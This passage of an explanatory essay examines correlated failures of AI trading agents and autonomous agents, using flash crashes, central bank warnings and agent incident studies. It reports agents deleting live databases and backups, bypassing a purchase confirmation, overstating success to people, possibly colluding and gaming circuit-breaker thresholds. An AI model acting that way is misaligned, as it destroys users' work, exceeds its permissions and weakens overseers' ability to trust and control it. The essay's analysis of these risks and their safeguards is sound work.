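With 100 agents and q = 1,000, this comes to 10,000 shares if the agents are independent, 33,000 if ρ is 0.1, and 55,000 if ρ is 0.3. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out, so even a large number of agents does little harm, but when agents share mistakes, their combined order grows almost in proportion to their number.

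Simulations provide some evidence that agents' trades are correlated. The survey describes one study in which similar prompts led to similar trading, and another in which market behavior depended on which model the agents used. In TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 language-model investors, optimism spread from agent to agent and produced bubbles. Human investors produce bubbles too, so the result doesn't show that replacing people with agents would make markets less stable.

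The risk also depends on the type of AI. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. As in a bank run, each investor's best choice depended on what the others did. Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. Language-model investors understood the structure of the problem but held differing beliefs, so they coordinated less and were harder to predict. A warning about "AI agents" in general may therefore be accurate for only one of these types.

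### The official warnings

In a speech on 30 June 2026, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from the original ones. Breeden did not say that this had happened, but raised the possibility of market-wide controls, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

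Such a control would have to avoid causing the problem it is meant to stop. If AI agents supplied most of the waiting orders, switching off only the agents would remove those orders and leave other sellers with few buyers. Stopping all trading would avoid this, but market-wide halts already do that, and they have a mixed record.

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude without detection or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

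Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall warned of collusion, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the committee's own assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

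Adrian, at the same forum as Breeden, was most concerned about fast automated trading spreading to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. The sterling and crypto crashes lend his concern some support because neither market had a shared system of trading halts, though both recovered from their lows without one.

Adrian discussed herding in a blog post on 23 July, suggesting that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel. Central Banking's *Central banks’ AI policies must ‘catch up’ with times* reported on the post, and interest.co.nz republished it. The post overstates the contrast with the past, because coding errors did not cause the Flash Crash of 2010, in which many firms' systems paused in response to the same price moves.

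The post also cites IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional funds do. This is the only warning here based on how AI-based investors have actually behaved. But faster trading doesn't necessarily amplify price swings, because a fund that quickly buys after a fall would dampen them.

| Claim | Who makes it | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| Agents react alike and deepen a fall | Breeden, Adrian | Conflicting simulations, and analogy with HFTs |
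| Agents collude | Hall, Adrian | Simulation |
| Agents threaten the supply of liquidity | Hall | A mathematical model, and analogy with HFTs |
| Some AI-based funds adjust holdings faster | Adrian's blog post | Observed in markets |

In slides for a talk at the Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026, the economist Markus Brunnermeier argues openly by analogy, treating earlier flash crashes as a warning that AI traders will make the market's reactions even more erratic. The reason he gives in the accompanying paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), is that agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand the agents. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people could still run them if the agents failed. The Flash Crash suggests this would be hard, since firms that went back to trading by hand could keep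 up with only some of their securities.

AI trading agents could fail for the same reason as high-frequency traders. If they share signals or risk limits, they could all stop buying at once, whether a person or a learning program wrote their rules. The analogy is weaker for speed, because language models usually take far longer to respond than programs that trade within milliseconds.

### The case for steadier prices

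Better-informed agents could make crashes smaller. If a share falls from $40 to $30 without news, an agent that can quickly confirm that nothing has happened to the company has a reason to buy. During the Flash Crash, market makers stayed away partly because they couldn't tell whether there had been a catastrophe. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites research suggesting that machine learning makes share prices more informative, but also notes the concern that similar strategies may make markets fragile. Both can be true, because an agent may value a company correctly on most days and still reach its risk limit on the worst day.

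Hansen similarly hypothesizes that agents more rational than people would make markets more stable. The Federal Reserve experiments support this for one cause of bubbles, copying other investors. But they provide little evidence about forced sales, which even a perfectly rational agent would have to make if its lender demanded repayment. Sales forced by debt or risk limits did much of the damage in 1987 and in the crypto crash of October 2025.

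Variety among agents could also help, if it means some are buying while others are selling. The language-model investors in *Ex Machina* held differing beliefs, which is modest evidence that such agents don't automatically act alike. But differing beliefs offer little protection if firms give every agent the same risk limit, such as an instruction to sell after a 5% loss.

Researchers could test for herding with existing methods. One common measure takes the gap between the share of traders buying a stock and the average share across all stocks, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. If 80 of 100 agents buy a stock when half of all trades are purchases, the measure is 0.30 minus about 0.04 for chance, or 0.26. None of the studies in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applied such a measure to live trading by agents.

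Central banks are starting with simulations. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April 2026 that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank and the Bundesbank are partners in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which will observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. BIS also plans to compare them with rule-based agents under stress. The comparison matters because ordinary programs already react together, and the warnings are about whether AI agents would be worse.

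## What carries over to AI agents outside markets

AI agents now write software, buy things and manage computer systems with little supervision. Some researchers treat the crashes of automated markets as a preview of how such agents could fail. The argument by analogy runs roughly as follows:

1. More capable agents make fewer mistakes.
2. Agents act faster than people and often have wide permissions, so each mistake can do more damage.
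3. Many agents run on the same few models, so they make the same mistakes at the same time.
4. Failures therefore become rarer but larger.

There is evidence for each premise, but it comes from separate tests of different systems, and hardly anyone has tested the conclusion directly.

### How often agents make mistakes

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In one set of tasks, agents handled 26 simulated airline customer-service requests and could issue refunds or change bookings. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. But overall reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, improved only slightly in two years.

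The researchers measured how often violations happened separately from how severe they were, as a test of "rarer but larger" requires. But their severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one, so it hides any fat tail by counting no violation as more than four times as bad as a minor one. Each agent also had only 130 runs, five at each of 26 tasks. By the 3/n rule that applies to Virtu's trading record, an agent with no severe violations in 130 runs could still commit one in up to 2.3% of runs.

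The closest thing to a direct test is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by insurers and AI researchers. It compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, but use grew about nineteenfold, so the number of incidents nearly quadrupled.

They also think the largest losses are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

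This fits the claim, but the evidence is weak. The incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, and much of it therefore reflects misuse by people. Neither example involves an agent taking an action. More incidents alone would also tend to make the largest loss bigger. With four times as many incidents and a tail exponent of 1.5, it would typically be about 2.5 times as large. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which benefits if businesses see the risk as serious but insurable. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

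Mistakes can also cluster within a single task. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, grades each task with several checks. Passing every check and failing at least four were both more common than they would have been if the agents' errors were independent. This held for leading models such as GPT-6 Astra, even after adjusting for task difficulty. An agent that misunderstands a task apparently tends to get much of it wrong, which is one way for failures to become rarer but larger.

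But training can also remove the largest errors. In a simulation of nuclear reactor control, *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) counted cases in which the reactor's power ended up more than 10% off target. There were 771 after the model was trained on 1,000 scenarios, 89 after 10,000 and none after 100,000. The test scenarios resembled the training scenarios, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar emergency.

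### Speed and permissions

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the cloud provider let a single command erase the data without confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the database. The agent also had credentials with broad permissions.

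The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Some of the loss may have been temporary, because ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the provider's chief executive helped restore data.

Speed explains little of this, since a person with the same access could have typed the same command. Knight Capital's loss grew for 45 minutes, so stopping the program sooner would have saved money. But here a single command did all the damage, so a kill switch would have come too late. A check before the command ran, similar to a pre-trade control, could have prevented the loss.

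Speed matters more when an agent takes many small actions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, a coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A person deleting files one at a time would have had hours to notice the mistake, though people can also delete a whole folder at once.

Other cases follow a similar pattern:

- In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that it held data on more than 1,200 executives.
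- Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.
- An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. It had access to the production server, and months of work were gone, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported.
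- OpenAI's Operator bypassed a confirmation step and bought something without the user's permission, Rabanser and colleagues note.

Cases like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records about agents. In 92 of them an agent failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Harmless failures rarely become public, so these figures don't show that most failures are harmful.

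The registry also can't show whether autonomy makes failures worse. Among the records in which a language-model agent or similar system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about systems that need a person's approval. But almost all the records in the second group describe flaws that researchers demonstrated or disclosed, rather than failures in use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which analyzes 695 incidents, notes that nobody had systematically studied how autonomy affects failures between people and agents. Its incidents also come from public databases, so it has no count of tasks that went well.

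### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Using several suppliers would protect against shared mistakes only if their models failed in different ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. One set of 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance, but they did so 60% of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

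If this is also true of agents, the errors that remain as models improve will be the ones they share. But a less worrying explanation is that accurate models mostly fail on hard or badly written questions, where one answer marked wrong may be especially plausible, or even correct.

Other studies also find that different models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama judged how prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and they often erred together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but the comparison is rough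 because those figures come from other research. Forecasters also share some error however they reason, because two who both give an event a 20% chance are wrong by the same amount if it happens.

Shared information can make different models act alike. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), groups of agents using three different models still usually crashed the market after the same headline. Communication can have a similar effect. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents were often more likely to succeed or fail together when they exchanged answers, although this varied greatly with the type of question.

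All these experiments gave every model the same problem. Agents at different companies mostly do different work, so their mistakes may be almost independent on an ordinary day. Those mistakes are likely to coincide when something reaches many agents at once, such as a model update or a misleading web page. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more agreeable, and the company reversed it about a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

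Trout and colleagues point out that most developers keep a backup model from another provider. This helps if a model goes offline, but not if it makes mistakes that nobody notices.

### A thousand agents

Shared mistakes could make AI agents' failures rarer but larger. Suppose that 1,000 agents each do one task per round, and each has a probability p of failing. The standard deviation of the number of failures is given by the formula for trading agents' combined orders, with √(p × (1 − p)) in place of q. If the agents are independent and the failure rate is 1%, there are 10 failures per round on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the failure rate drops to 0.1% but the correlation between agents' failures is 0.3, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 17.

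A correlation of 0.3 is high for such rare failures. It means that when one agent fails, any other has about a 30% chance of failing too, instead of the usual 0.1%. But the correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst rounds are, since the table shows two different patterns with the same failure rate and correlation.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger affects some agents | Shared trigger affects all agents |
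|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per agent | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average failures per round | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Most rounds | 4 to 16 failures | No failures | None or one |
| Bad rounds | More than 20 failures in 0.15% of rounds | About 300 failures, once in 300 rounds | 1,000 failures, once in 3,300 rounds |

Average damage is 90% lower when failures are correlated, but every shared failure would overwhelm a support team that can repair only 50 at a time, which independent failures would almost never do.

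Adding more agents barely helps, because with a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the fraction that fails never drops below 1.7 percentage points. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to show why asking more copies of a model can't average out an error they share.

Correlations between pairs of AI models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. On multiple-choice questions, this almost never happened, even on the same subjects.

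The example assumes a correlation of 0.3, which may not be realistic when only one task in a thousand fails. The forecasting study used 568 questions, far too few to measure errors that rare. The example's pattern does resemble the trading record, in which jumps in single shares became rarer while simultaneous jumps across many shares became more common.

### What limited the damage in markets

Markets had several protections that most agents lack.

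| In markets | Coding agents | Purchasing agents | Infrastructure agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rebound | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Backups and earlier versions, if the agent can't delete them | Refunds, if the seller agrees | Operators can restore settings, but can't undo an outage |
| Common record of every order | Separate company logs | Separate records at sellers, banks and agent operators | Separate operator logs |
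| Position limits | Restricted permissions | Spending caps | Limits on what the agent can change |
| A venue can stop everyone | None | None | None |

The rebound in prices is the hardest feature of markets to replace elsewhere, because nobody profits automatically from restoring a stranger's database. When Accenture's shares fell to one cent in 2010, by contrast, anyone who noticed had a reason to buy them.

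Limits are the easiest safeguard to copy because a company can set them on its own. PocketOS would probably have kept its database if the agent's credentials had worked only in the test environment.

A common record of what AI agents do would help researchers most. After the Flash Crash, researchers could follow every futures trade and the accounts on both sides. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of sources on AI agents and still couldn't calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete.

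An exchange can halt trading for everyone. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a model provider, which could switch off a faulty model for all its customers. That would itself be a shared failure for companies that depend on the model, and it wouldn't stop models that companies run on their own computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once agents from several organizations work in the same environment, no single organization can intervene across the whole system.

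### Circuit breakers for groups of agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the Flash Crash as an example of programs interacting too quickly for humans to oversee. It suggests that regulators could require agents to pause or return to earlier strategies when a group of them behaves abnormally. For the most important systems, it also considers staggering model updates and limiting how many agents can interact.

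Staggering updates is the most direct way to limit shared mistakes. If a faulty update reaches only 50 of 1,000 agents on the first day, and someone notices the fault that day, at most 50 agents can fail because of it. But security fixes would also arrive later.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more complete system, in which agents would trade services inside a controlled market. A circuit breaker would monitor the market for warning signs, such as a sudden surge in transactions or one group of agents taking over too many resources. It would first slow down the agents involved or raise their costs, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. Every agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner, and tamper-proof logs would record what it did.

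They raise serious objections to their own proposals. They recommend triggers that change and remain secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. This might also keep agents from rushing to act before a pause, like the magnet effect in share trading, but businesses can't prepare for a rule they can't see. Agents might also overwhelm the people who check their actions, and anyone who took over the central controls could disable or misuse them. Many of the measures don't exist yet, and most current agents don't work inside a market that could enforce them.

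Stopping automated activity can also cause problems. In August 2015, trading pauses in some shares made it harder to value funds that owned them. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, and other agents may be waiting for its results. A circuit breaker for agents would need rules for how to stop safely as well as when to stop.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes requiring a delay between an agent's decision and its transaction. There is little evidence that delays make market crashes milder, but they may suit some AI agents better than they suit traders, because waiting ten minutes before deleting a database usually does almost no harm, while a trader can lose money by waiting one second.

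Existing defenses, such as limits on the number of requests and automatic switches to a backup model, help one company manage its workload but don't contain harmful behavior across many companies, Trout and colleagues write. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) argues mathematically that separating and diversifying agents affects how failures spread, but that only preventing failures or removing what the agents have in common lowers the minimum level of shared risk. This is a reason to prioritize prevention over circuit breakers, which act only after something has gone wrong.

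### Where the analogy breaks down

Language-model agents can reason about context, but they don't do so reliably. The selling program in the Flash Crash took no account of price, whereas an agent can consider why a command looks dangerous or check whether a database is live. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool failures well, but some performed worse when the same instruction was worded differently.

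*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in ordinary conditions and with hazards. Agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs with several hazards. One hazard, a boundary that agents weren't allowed to cross, probably caused most of the increase, since it alone raised the figure to 25%. With several hazards, agents also overstated their success in 61% of runs, up from 27%. False reports of success are dangerous because they delay people from discovering failures.

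Markets also have unusually tight feedback. Each sale can move a price that every other trader sees almost immediately, which can set off more sales. A coding agent that deletes one company's database doesn't give another company's agent a reason to do the same. Shared mistakes outside markets therefore mostly add up rather than causing more mistakes. Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent are one possible exception, but Trout and colleagues report only demonstrations of these and no major losses.

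The same feedback helps markets recover, because traders can see when a price has fallen too far. But a subtle error in software can stay hidden for years, as the defect at Knight did. Failures among coding agents may therefore spread less than market crashes but last longer.

Purchasing agents are probably more like traders. If thousands of them order early because of a rumored shortage, they can cause the shortage, and each product that sells out gives the remaining agents another reason to buy.
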